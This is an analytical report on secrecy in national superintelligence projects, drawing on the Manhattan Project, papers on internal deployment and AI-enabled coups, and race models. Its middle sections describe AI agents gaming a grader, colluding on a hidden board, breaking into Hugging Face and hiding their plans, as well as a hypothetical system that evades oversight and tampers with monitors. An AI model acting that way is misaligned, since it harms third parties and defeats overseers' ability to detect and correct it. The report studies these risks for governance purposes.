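Flerov had an obvious reason to play down the spies. But Haynes's claim about manpower is hard to reconcile with estimates cited by Wellerstein that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet bomb, roughly as many as on the American one. Both men accept that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without espionage. It tested its first in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. If the spies saved it two years, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly to about six years. By Szilard's estimate, compartmentalisation delayed the American bomb by nearly as much time as espionage saved the Soviet Union.

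Secrecy seems to have worked better against Germany, its main target. American investigators found no German espionage against the project. But Wellerstein (2013) warns in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence that it knew nothing. German officials may have heard reports and not believed them, or not passed them to the right people.

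### Bohr, Franck and Szilard

Several scientists objected to their governments' plans for the bomb, but because of the secrecy they could appeal only to the people already in charge. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had the best access to them. He had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and visited Los Alamos, and he expected the Soviet Union to build its own bomb before long. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell Stalin of the project's existence before using the bomb, but to withhold the technical details until the powers had agreed on controls.

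Bohr made his case to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt in August. Churchill dismissed him, while Roosevelt seemed sympathetic. But in September the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and ordered inquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. By then Fuchs had been informing Soviet intelligence for three years, so the Soviet government already knew the project existed.

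In July 1945 Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, and Washington did not propose international control until the Baruch Plan in 1946. Bohr's approach of telling the Soviets earlier might have failed anyway, since Stalin could have taken the news as a threat and built his own bomb just as fast. But secrecy gave him just as much reason to be suspicious, and it offered no chance of an agreement.

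The scientists in Chicago had more trouble getting a hearing. The younger ones organised seminars on the bomb's consequences despite army orders to meet only in twos and threes, according to CERN Courier. In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memo for Roosevelt and asked Albert Einstein to help him get an appointment. Szilard was not allowed to tell Einstein about his work, so Einstein could do little more than vouch for him. Roosevelt died before Szilard could meet him.

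In June a committee under Franck argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb to foreign observers in an uninhabited place. The government's scientific advisers, who included Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, replied that they could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war.

Szilard then drafted the *Szilard Petition*, dated 17 July 1945, which 70 other scientists signed. It opens with a warning that discoveries unknown to the American people could affect the country's welfare. The signatories asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had refused surrender terms published in detail. They sent it through official channels, and neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before the attack on Hiroshima.

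Secrecy limited dissent but did not silence it. Bohr met Roosevelt and Churchill, and officials considered Franck's main proposal before rejecting it. The Szilard petition is the clearest case of harm, because in an open debate its signatories could have published it and Truman would have heard of it within a day. That might not have changed his mind, since many Americans would have supported anything that promised to end the war. But secrecy also kept the objections from legislators, journalists and allied governments who might have taken them up.

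### After the German threat

Many of the scientists had joined because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), that fear lasted until 1944, when Alsos, an intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, found that Germany had made little progress. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist with the British team, left Los Alamos at the end of that year because he no longer saw a reason to continue, but almost nobody followed him.

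The spending continued too. In a comment below Wellerstein's article, Stan Norris lists the project's monthly expenditure from an official history. The figures for January to August 1945 add up to about $454 million, roughly a quarter of everything the project had spent by then. By April, Groves (1945) was justifying the bomb in his *Memorandum* to Secretary of War Stimson as a way to end the war sooner and save American lives. He added that the country's future would be "much safer" if it continued to lead in atomic weapons. This second reason would still apply after Germany and Japan had surrendered.

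Secrecy was probably not the main reason the project continued. The United States was still fighting Japan, and a fully informed Congress would very likely have paid for the last eight months of work. But secrecy meant that fewer people could ask whether the project was still necessary. According to Jackson's summary of Vince Houghton's *The Nuclear Spies* in *Book Review Roundtable*, Groves also controlled the intelligence effort against Germany's bomb programme. The officer building the American bomb was therefore in charge of finding out whether Germany had one. He does not seem to have distorted the answer, but few people outside his command could have checked it.

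### Would the air catch fire?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. The explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which could heat the air nearby and make more nuclei fuse, until the reaction spread around the world.

The reaction could spread through the air only if fusion released energy faster than the burning air lost it, mainly through radiation. Hans Bethe, who later headed theoretical physics at Los Alamos, calculated that the losses would be greater and the reaction would die out. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller reached the same conclusion in a detailed report in 1946, even though they chose assumptions that favoured ignition. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and they had little experimental data.

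The Manhattan Project's study of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere is the best evidence that people inside a secret project can check a catastrophic risk. The project's scientists thought of the danger three years before the first test, and the people who could do the calculation were already working on the bomb. But they were also lucky that known physics could answer the question and that a sceptical colleague could check the answer on paper.

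Nobody outside the project could examine the calculation or say how small the chance of an error had to be, although everyone on Earth would have suffered from a mistake. The successful test in July 1945 shows that the answer was right, but not that the checking was good enough, because a careless team that reached the same answer would have had the same result.

### How Britain lost its share

British scientists had made important early discoveries about the bomb, but Britain could not afford a full programme during the war and reluctantly accepted American leadership. When British officials came to the United States in late 1942, they found that the Americans were using compartmentalisation as "a convenient excuse" for withholding information, in the words of the National Counterintelligence Center. The rule was meant to guard against foreign spies, but the Americans had begun using it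 to bargain with an ally.

Churchill and Roosevelt settled the dispute in August 1943 with the Quebec Agreement. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it without the other's consent. British scientists then joined the project. In September 1944 Roosevelt promised Churchill that full cooperation would continue after the war.

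Both promises were secret, which made them easier to break. Most members of Congress did not know about them when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which banned sharing atomic information with any other country, including Britain. American officials could not find their copy of Roosevelt's 1944 promise because someone had filed it with naval papers. Britain could hardly appeal to the American public over an agreement the public had never heard of. It built its own bomb, which it tested in 1952, and close cooperation did not resume until 1958.

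Aschenbrenner's proposal to bring allies into an American superintelligence project through a similar pact has the same weakness. Congress can pass a law that breaks a president's secret promise without knowing the promise exists. The allies would be better protected if Congress approved a public treaty and if they kept something the project needed, such as data centres on their own territory.

### What carries over to AI

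The most obvious difference is who does the work. An opinion article in Mint calls the two efforts "polar opposites" because the US government started and supervised the bomb project and understood its science. In a Financial Times column on the Genesis Mission, the historian Adam Tooze similarly objects that the leading figures in AI are business people with huge conflicts of interest, whereas scientists, soldiers and officials built the bomb. A government that wanted to hide a superintelligence project would have to take over companies whose staff, investors and rivals already know much about the work. Groves, by contrast, started with a field in which physicists had begun to withhold their own papers in 1940.

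Unlike the atomic bomb, AI also has customers outside government. The bomb's builders lost no sales by keeping it secret, but AI companies pay for much of their research by selling access to their models. A secret national programme would have to replace that money or keep selling weaker systems. Users also find faults that developers miss, and a project that stopped releasing its best systems would lose this help just as those systems became more dangerous.

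Theft would probably matter more for superintelligence than it did for the bomb. Fuchs could give the Soviet Union a design, but its engineers still needed years to build reactors and produce plutonium. A thief who copied model weights would need only the compute to run them, so the case for keeping the content of the work strictly secret is stronger than it was in 1945. But what happened at Los Alamos suggests that background checks and fences will not reliably stop a trusted scientist who wants to help another country.

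Finally, the Manhattan Project had a clear test of success. The bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and two days later Groves reported to Stimson that the blast had probably equalled at least 15,000 tons of TNT. AI systems improve gradually, and experts disagree about what would count as AGI, let alone superintelligence. A system could pass all its builders' tests and still be dangerous in a way they had not considered. Bethe could calculate whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere before anyone exploded one, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate whether a superintelligence would stay under control.

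## Does secrecy make a superintelligence project more dangerous from the inside?

Critics of secret AI development make two arguments that would apply even if no other country were trying to build superintelligence. The first is that a project that hides its work may build a system nobody can control, because too few people could notice a mistake. The second is that if the project does keep control, a small group gains the means to rule everyone else. Both arguments apply to companies as well as governments, and most of the recent evidence comes from companies.

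### The error argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads a research non-profit, makes both arguments in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He first predicts that AGI will exist for some months before the public hears of it. He guesses that companies already take three to nine months to announce a new capability. He expects them to wait longer once they have AGI, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors who race harder, and officials who might shut them down.

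Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) also expect the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that build them. Their report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, uses "internal deployment" to mean the use of a system only within its developer's organisation. If a system can do AI research, its developer may gain more by keeping it than by selling it, so the public might never get to use some of the best systems.

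A delay of a few months matters more if AI speeds up AI research. Stix and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient every year, and they imagine an AI system that raises the annual gain to ninefold. This would double the pace of progress, because a threefold gain would take six months instead of a year, although they call it a tripling. Even at that rate, the hundred-thousandfold gain that Forethought imagines within one year would take more than five years. But each new system could also speed up work on the next one. Outsiders can test released models to see how fast the technology is moving, but they could not do this with a hidden one.

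Kokotajlo expects only a few dozen employees to be responsible for finding out whether the new system can be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to act on. When physicists asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, they could use equations to answer the question. Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to have arguments with equally high stakes but "fewer calculations and more speculation".

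The project would also keep most critics out, because any outside expert could leak information. Kokotajlo thinks company leaders would tell the president about the system even if their motives were selfish. The president might shut down a secret project if he first learned of it from an employee who exposed it, but if he had already agreed to protect it from China, he would be more likely to think the employee a traitor. Yet the president would lack the expertise to judge the project's safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use.

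In a secret project, the people who most wanted to proceed would judge whether it was safe. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, the engineers could retrain the system so that people could monitor its reasoning, but this would take a lot of time and money and make the system less powerful. In another, the system has behaved well so far, but it may only be pretending to have the goals its builders wanted. A leader afraid of losing a race has an obvious reason to skip the retraining in the first case and to trust the system in the second.

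The argument's last premise is that an AI system might hide some of its own errors. When a rocket explodes, its builders look for the fault and try again, but an AI system with the wrong goals might try to stop people from noticing and correcting them. Kokotajlo thinks a single failure of this kind could be catastrophic if the system were more capable than its builders and they had trusted it with important work.

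Stix and colleagues describe a hypothetical example of how this could happen. A company tells an AI system to improve its research. The system cuts the cost of training by two-thirds, so the company gives it more resources and more autonomy. Ethics reviews and legal checks then slow it down. Each time it quietly works around one of them, its research goes better and the training process rewards it, until avoiding oversight becomes a habit. It might eventually sabotage safety research or tamper with the software that monitors it. Researchers have seen AI models attempt clumsy versions of such deception in controlled experiments.

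Kokotajlo thinks secret development would most likely produce a misaligned AGI that its overseers believe is aligned. The case against secrecy needs only a weaker claim, that outsiders would find some dangerous faults that insiders miss. This is plausible if, as he estimates, openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. But a system that could fool its builders might fool outsiders too, and Kokotajlo concedes that the same few people would still make the decisions. Openness would help most if outsiders could also put pressure on those people, which the scientists who opposed the atomic bombing of Japan could not do.

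### The power argument

A ruler normally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey orders, officials have to collect taxes, and engineers have to keep the electricity on. A coup can fail if enough of them refuse, and that possibility deters people from attempting one. AI systems that did the same work and always obeyed would remove this check. Aschenbrenner used this point to argue against leaving superintelligence to a chief executive, but it applies just as well to a president or the head of a government project.

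In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a few people take power. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him alone. A developer could train hidden loyalties into a system that other people use without suspecting them. Or a small group could have exclusive access to an AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as hacking and planning.

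Secrecy makes hidden loyalties harder to find, since fewer people can inspect the system. Stix and colleagues point out that giving a system such a loyalty might not require special training. Developers often give a model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before each user's request. An employee who could change the prompt could instruct the system always to serve the employee's interests. In early 2025 the system prompt for Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, reportedly included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineer seemed to confirm this. The episode was trivial compared with a coup, but it shows that hidden instructions can favour particular people. Outsiders had a chance to notice because Grok was a public product.

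A secret project exists largely to keep access exclusive. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted use of their company's next model. They might start with harmless tasks and gradually start using it for their own ends. Corporate wrongdoing usually requires subordinates, who may object, and leaves a paper trail, but an AI system could do much of the work without involving subordinates or leaving a trail.

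Kokotajlo suggests that even well-meaning project leaders might have a motive to keep power. After a dangerous race, they may fear standing trial for reckless decisions if they give it up. They might then ask their AI how to avoid this and get very good advice. He once thought the best protection against tyranny was for good people to reach AGI first, but he now expects the situation to be so chaotic that good people would be tempted too.

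The power argument assumes that AI can replace people who do physical work, which may take time. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo himself expected the main limit on AGI's influence to be its lack of robots and other infrastructure. Until those existed, a plotter would still need some soldiers. But a group with superhuman skill at persuasion and hacking might need far fewer soldiers than past plotters did, so the need for their cooperation could become a weaker check on power long before robots removed it.

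The error argument applies to AI that won't obey its builders and the power argument to AI that will, so they can't both be true of the same system at once. Optimism about control still doesn't answer both, because someone who expects engineers to solve the control problem has less reason to fear an accident but more reason to ask whose orders the system will follow.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers build systems that refuse to help with coups, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several independent groups have access to the most powerful capabilities. Stix and colleagues want companies to set rules on who may use an unreleased system and for what, create an internal board to enforce them, and tell government agencies what their unreleased systems can do. Reporting to agencies would be a much weaker safeguard in a national programme, because the agency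 that received the information might answer to the same president as the project. Congress or the courts would have to do the checking instead.

### The Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, could hack. It mistakenly gave them some problems that were impossible to solve. About 1,200 agents worked together to cheat, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They swapped tips on a secret message board, studied the system that graded them, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

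The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, traced it to its own agents and told Hugging Face on 20 July, and informed the public on 21 July. The outside investigators published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

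The victim announced the attack three days before OpenAI noticed anything wrong. *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times article reprinted by The Indian Express, reports that the agents had by then been breaking into systems for two months without anyone realising. They had also entered a cluster of OpenAI's own computers and obtained keys that exposed some of its internal data on the public internet. OpenAI had strong reason to protect its own network and still missed this. The episode strongly supports the premise that insiders overlook dangerous behaviour, though it doesn't prove that more openness would have revealed it sooner.

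The investigation is better evidence of what outsiders can add. OpenAI invited Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety group. Their report included new details of how the agents had coordinated their plans and tried to hide them. But OpenAI restricted them to the week of the Hugging Face attack and let them read the agents' logs only in its San Francisco offices, where they had six days. Cotra said their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over those six days, and they didn't understand how the agents had organised themselves until the last day. They might well have learned more from a longer visit.

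Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, thinks the investigators may not have seen the most important part. He told the New York Times that the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure probably matters more for judging how severe the incident was and whether the company has fixed the problem. OpenAI's report covers the full two months, but in less depth than METR's report on one week.

The investigators also had far more material than they could read. OpenAI gave them over 1,000 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, to analyse them. Wijk told the New York Times that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning. The team noticed no deliberate lies but, according to Mother Jones, was not confident it would have caught one. The error argument's usual remedy is more human critics,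 but if AI systems produce more text than people can read, extra critics help only if they also have AI tools they can trust.

Anthropic took longer to disclose its incidents. It announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during faulty tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Victims and the public therefore cannot rely on such incidents being announced as quickly as OpenAI's was.

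A classified government programme might have prevented the attack. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a government project physically disconnect the data centres it uses for training from other networks, which would make an escape to the internet much harder. If the agents had still got out, Hugging Face could have disclosed the break-in as it did in July, because it would not have needed the programme's permission. The programme's staff could also have traced the attack to their own agents.

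Secrecy would have made the most difference after that. A government hiding the programme's existence could hardly have told Hugging Face who had attacked it, and would have had even more reason to stay silent if the victim had been foreign. It might have asked cleared experts to investigate, but it would not have published their report. Legislators who did not know about the programme could not have asked what went wrong. If the government had kept only the programme's content secret, it could have taken every step OpenAI took, though officials would still have had to choose to.

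OpenAI could also choose whether to report the attack. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of Congress from Virginia, told the New York Times that he believed the attack was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that current rules require very little disclosure about systems used only inside the companies that develop them, and that most obligations begin when a company releases a system. Private development is therefore a weak standard for judging how open a government programme is. Still, a company's victims, employees and competitors can usually speak about it without breaking secrecy laws.

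### What secrecy protects

Secrecy makes theft harder, and Kokotajlo accepts this as a reason to keep model weights secret, since he doesn't want terrorists to have them. But unlike supporters of broader secrecy, he wants the public to know what the newest systems can do and scientists to be able to study them and criticise the safety case. He used to oppose this openness because he thought it would make competitors race harder. He changed his mind partly because he thinks they are already racing about as hard as they can, and partly because he expects Chinese spies to learn the facts whether or not Americans do.

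His argument is more convincing about the Chinese government than about everyone else. Smaller companies and criminal groups don't have China's intelligence services, so an announcement could reveal a new capability to them. But they would learn much less from a test score than from a description of how the developer achieved it, and a project could publish the score alone.

Some safety research is dangerous in itself. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project to test whether its models could guide an amateur through every step of making and using a biological weapon. If a model could do this, the full transcript of the test would be close to a manual. Even an open project could not reasonably publish it, but the project could still tell the public that the model had crossed a danger threshold and let cleared experts examine the details. Stix and colleagues similarly recommend that companies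 share information about their unreleased systems with selected staff and government agencies.

Supporters of a national programme mainly hope that a project with a secure lead could slow down. Competing companies find it hard to keep promises to pause. In 2025, Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a single government project could set one standard for when to stop, without the risk that a domestic competitor would ignore it.

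That would be an advantage, but the project's leaders would have to use it well. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, has an ending in which the leading developer slows down just in time to make its AI safe. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that this was a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for. Leaders on that path must recognise the danger, believe the evidence and give up part of their lead while they still can. Secrecy may help give them time to do this, but it also excludes many of the people who could persuade them that slowing down is necessary.

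### Making a central project safer

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should start its own AGI project. She interviewed specialists in AI safety and governance about how such a project could avoid disaster. Her abstract mentions four priorities, but her paper gives only three. She says the project should keep measuring how hard it is to control AI that is more intelligent than people, and remain able to stop if the evidence is bad. It should also decide early what it will do if it succeeds, including how to use its advantage without violence or taking away other countries' sovereignty.

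She then proposes seven safety features. Several would work mostly within the project, while others depend on people outside it.

| Safety feature | What it involves | Who is needed from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report dangerous capabilities quickly and have protected ways to disagree | Congress, to strengthen the law on whistleblowers |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can stop a training run, and senior officials decide on longer pauses | Nobody for a short pause |
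| Board oversight | Technical experts approve or forbid the most dangerous steps | Congress, to give the board its powers, and independent experts to sit on it |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks safety practices and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Ideally, a special inspector general |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts follow foreign progress and plan for crises | Officials independent of the people building AGI |
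| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check that countries are keeping to an AI treaty | Chip companies and foreign governments |
| Automated research plan | The board limits how far AI may speed up AI research | Nobody besides the board |

The reporting system draws on older government practice. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased compute by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous capability on a list. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a version of CRITIC, the channel through which US agencies send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

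An employee who thought a model was dangerous could halt its training immediately, as a worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. One designated person would carry out the order. That person would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might then have an hour to justify the halt in writing, and the board would make the final decision on resuming. Longer pauses would require approval from more senior staff, to limit sabotage by people who only claimed to be worried.

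The project would also need the board's approval before training began, after the first stage of training, before staff used the system, and before the system received new permissions. Each time, the technical team would have to make a safety case and win more than a simple majority of the board's votes. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to nuclear regulation, under which a reactor's designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

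She acknowledges that nobody can yet make a watertight safety case for an AI system much more advanced than today's, so a project that obeyed her rules would probably have to pause. Pausing would be very hard for a government that had started the project to win a race, and its leaders would have a strong incentive to change the rules or appoint a more agreeable board.

For that reason, the board and the auditors need outsiders most. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to make the board's decisions binding, unlike the advice of the scientists who consulted on the atomic bomb. One of her models is the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Similar rules would at least make it harder for a president to choose only people who agree with him.

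Qualified members could be hard to find. A survey of 111 AI experts found that most had never heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and the project might already have hired many of those who had. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research. These organisations are small, and three of their specialists worked late into the night on one week of one company's logs during the Hugging Face investigation.

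Short pauses and internal reports need fewer outsiders, but they depend on the board taking warnings seriously. Foreign intelligence also needs some independence, because if the people building AGI also estimated China's progress, they could exaggerate it to justify going faster. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore keep development and intelligence strictly separate, whereas Groves was responsible for both on the Manhattan Project.

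Her plan guards against mistakes much better than against abuse of power. She says concentration of power is outside her paper's scope, although she wants the project to prepare for an attempted coup by its own members. Her board would judge whether a system was technically safe but would have no say in how the government used it strategically. A president could therefore pass every checkpoint with a perfectly obedient AI and then use it against his opponents. Preventing this would require limits on how the system is used, and someone outside the president's control with enough access to enforce them.

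### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The pledges came about two weeks after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and embedded evaluators could avoid some of the problems METR's team had. Evaluators who worked at a company all year would already know its systems when something went wrong. They might also notice a danger before it harmed anyone, which investigators who arrive after an attack cannot do.

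Permanent access would not make the evaluators independent. If a company chooses them, sets their terms and can dismiss them, they have a reason to avoid offending it. METR's team thanked OpenAI and, as the New York Times points out, said in a footnote that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told the newspaper that safety specialists get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also have intellectual property to protect. She thinks AI companies could grant the same access.

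A national programme could embed evaluators as well. They would need security clearances and could be prosecuted for revealing classified information. Whether they made the project safer would depend on whom they could report to. Evaluators who reported only to the project's director would add little to the work of its own safety staff. If the law let them report directly to a congressional committee and Hastings-Woodhouse's board, they could raise an alarm without publishing anything that would help a thief.

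## How do rival states react to a programme they cannot see?

A government that suspects a rival of secretly building superintelligence has to act on guesses. It could speed up its own work, sabotage the rival's, or hold back and hope the rival does the same. As far as the public knows, no government has had to make this decision yet. Most arguments about it therefore rest on simple mathematical models, along with some Cold War history and a few war games.

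### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of Bostrom's argument that competition makes developers careless. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, representing its skill and resources, and chooses a safety effort, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

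A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds that outcome. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety effort s, the laggard can overtake it only by dropping its own safety effort just below s − d. Overtaking would then be worth about s − d to the laggard, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by the value of the leader's victory. The laggard will stay behind as long as

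s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader's safety effort can therefore be at most d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1. If the leader took more care, the laggard would gain by reducing its own safety effort to overtake it.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can make a safety effort of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader can make an effort of 0.8, and the risk falls to 20 per cent. Doubling the lead would have the same effect. The leader's caution thus depends partly on how much the laggard fears losing, which the leader may be able to change.

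The model is crude. It assumes that precautions always slow a team down, which Brundage doubted, and that the race ends with the first AI. It also treats a disaster as no worse than the most hated rival's victory, and someone who fears human extinction would disagree. If a disaster has a payoff of −1 instead of 0, then by the reasoning above the leader can double its safety effort, from 0.4 to 0.8 in the first example, because the laggard is less willing to gamble. Governments' beliefs about the danger can therefore matter as much as who is ahead.

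### Why more information can mean more danger

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and his co-authors, compares three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows all capabilities. In this model, more knowledge usually increases the risk of disaster. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a risk of zero when no team knows any capability, 33 per cent when each knows its own, and 42 per cent when every team knows them all.

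A team that doesn't know its own capability has an even chance of winning. Taking fewer precautions would make it only slightly more likely to win, but would make any victory more dangerous. A team that knows its own capability can do better by taking more precautions when it is strong and fewer when it is weak. With maximum enmity, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety effort of 0.25, while a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75. The weakest teams are therefore the most reckless, but they seldom win because they can beat only a rival that is even weaker.

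When teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races, because even two very strong teams will abandon most of their precautions if they find they are nearly level. If each team knows only its own capability, the danger is greatest when both are weak. When capabilities vary widely, two teams are more likely to be close together than to both be weak, so it is more dangerous for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

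Secrecy seems to have an advantage, because a state that hides its progress cannot start a neck-and-neck sprint. However, the safest case requires developers to be ignorant of their own abilities, which no government could arrange. Armstrong and colleagues also found that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. They add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

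Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, weakened the result further by adding luck. In the original model the highest score always wins, but real research is less predictable. Their version adds a "decisiveness" parameter, which sets how reliably a better score leads to victory. When decisiveness is zero, all teams are equally likely to win. When it is 6, a team whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 77 per cent chance of winning.

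In one model of such races, public knowledge of rivals' progress is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In the main example, with enmity of 0.9, the threshold is a decisiveness of about 6. Below that, cutting corners on safety doesn't improve a state's chances enough to justify the danger, even when rivals are close. Public knowledge then does more good than harm, because a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to take risks.

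A technology race tends to become more decisive as the technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident enough to forecast when they would have a bomb. On this account, openness is safest early, while nobody knows which approach will work, and more dangerous near the end. If AI companies are right that they already know roughly how to reach superintelligence, the race may be entering its more decisive stage.

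### What secrecy did in earlier races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War examples. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out long-range missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would decide they were too far behind to compete. The Americans could not check the claim, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. So the United States hurried to build its own. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

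The fear of a German bomb that drove the Manhattan Project was a similar mistake. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the American bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In both cases, a government that could not see its rival's progress assumed the worst.

Public knowledge of a rival's progress also set off a race in 1957. The United States had underestimated the Soviet satellite programme, and President Eisenhower had not treated the American one as urgent. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, he gave the delayed American project priority, and the first American satellite reached orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons without provoking its rivals to build their own.

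The researchers chose cases that fit the model, so these cases illustrate it better than they test it. South Africa was also in no position to race the superpowers, so it may be a poor guide to the United States and China. The missile race is a closer parallel to an AI programme whose existence is known but whose progress is secret. Khrushchev's secrecy hid Soviet weakness, but it also left him unable to reassure the Americans when doing so would have helped him.

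### Sharing and openness can pull in opposite directions

A shared project would usually require members to reveal more about their capabilities, which can raise the risk. But it would also give them a stake in each other's success. *Racing to the Precipice* recommends that rivals share technology, merge their projects or agree on common aims, because each could reduce enmity.

In the two-team example with maximum enmity, the risk is 33 per cent if the teams keep their capabilities private. Opening both projects to inspection without changing how the teams feel about losing would raise it to 42 per cent. If the agreement also halved their enmity, the risk would fall to 23 per cent. The exact figures mean little, but they show why an agreement to exchange information might do harm unless it also shares the benefits.

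Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state may fear losing because it hates its rival or because the technology is so powerful that losing would be ruinous. A credible promise of money, medicines or security could lower enmity in this sense by making a loss less harmful, even if the two governments continued to dislike each other.

A merger would also reduce the number of competitors. In the same example, with maximum enmity and public knowledge, the risk is 67 per cent with five teams and 42 per cent with two. If every serious competitor joined one project, nobody would be left to race. A project that united only the United States and its allies would still compete with China, and might worry China more than separate companies do.

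### How big is the lead, and does it help?

*The Manhattan Trap* describes the United States and its allies as uniquely placed to build superintelligence, although it says China may be able to compete. Comparing publicly available AI systems can show which country has released the better one, but not what each country is holding back. If companies keep new capabilities quiet for months, as Kokotajlo suspects, these comparisons would be unreliable when countries are only a few months apart. Theft makes the lead still harder to judge, since a country could obtain its rival's best system without showing any progress of its own.

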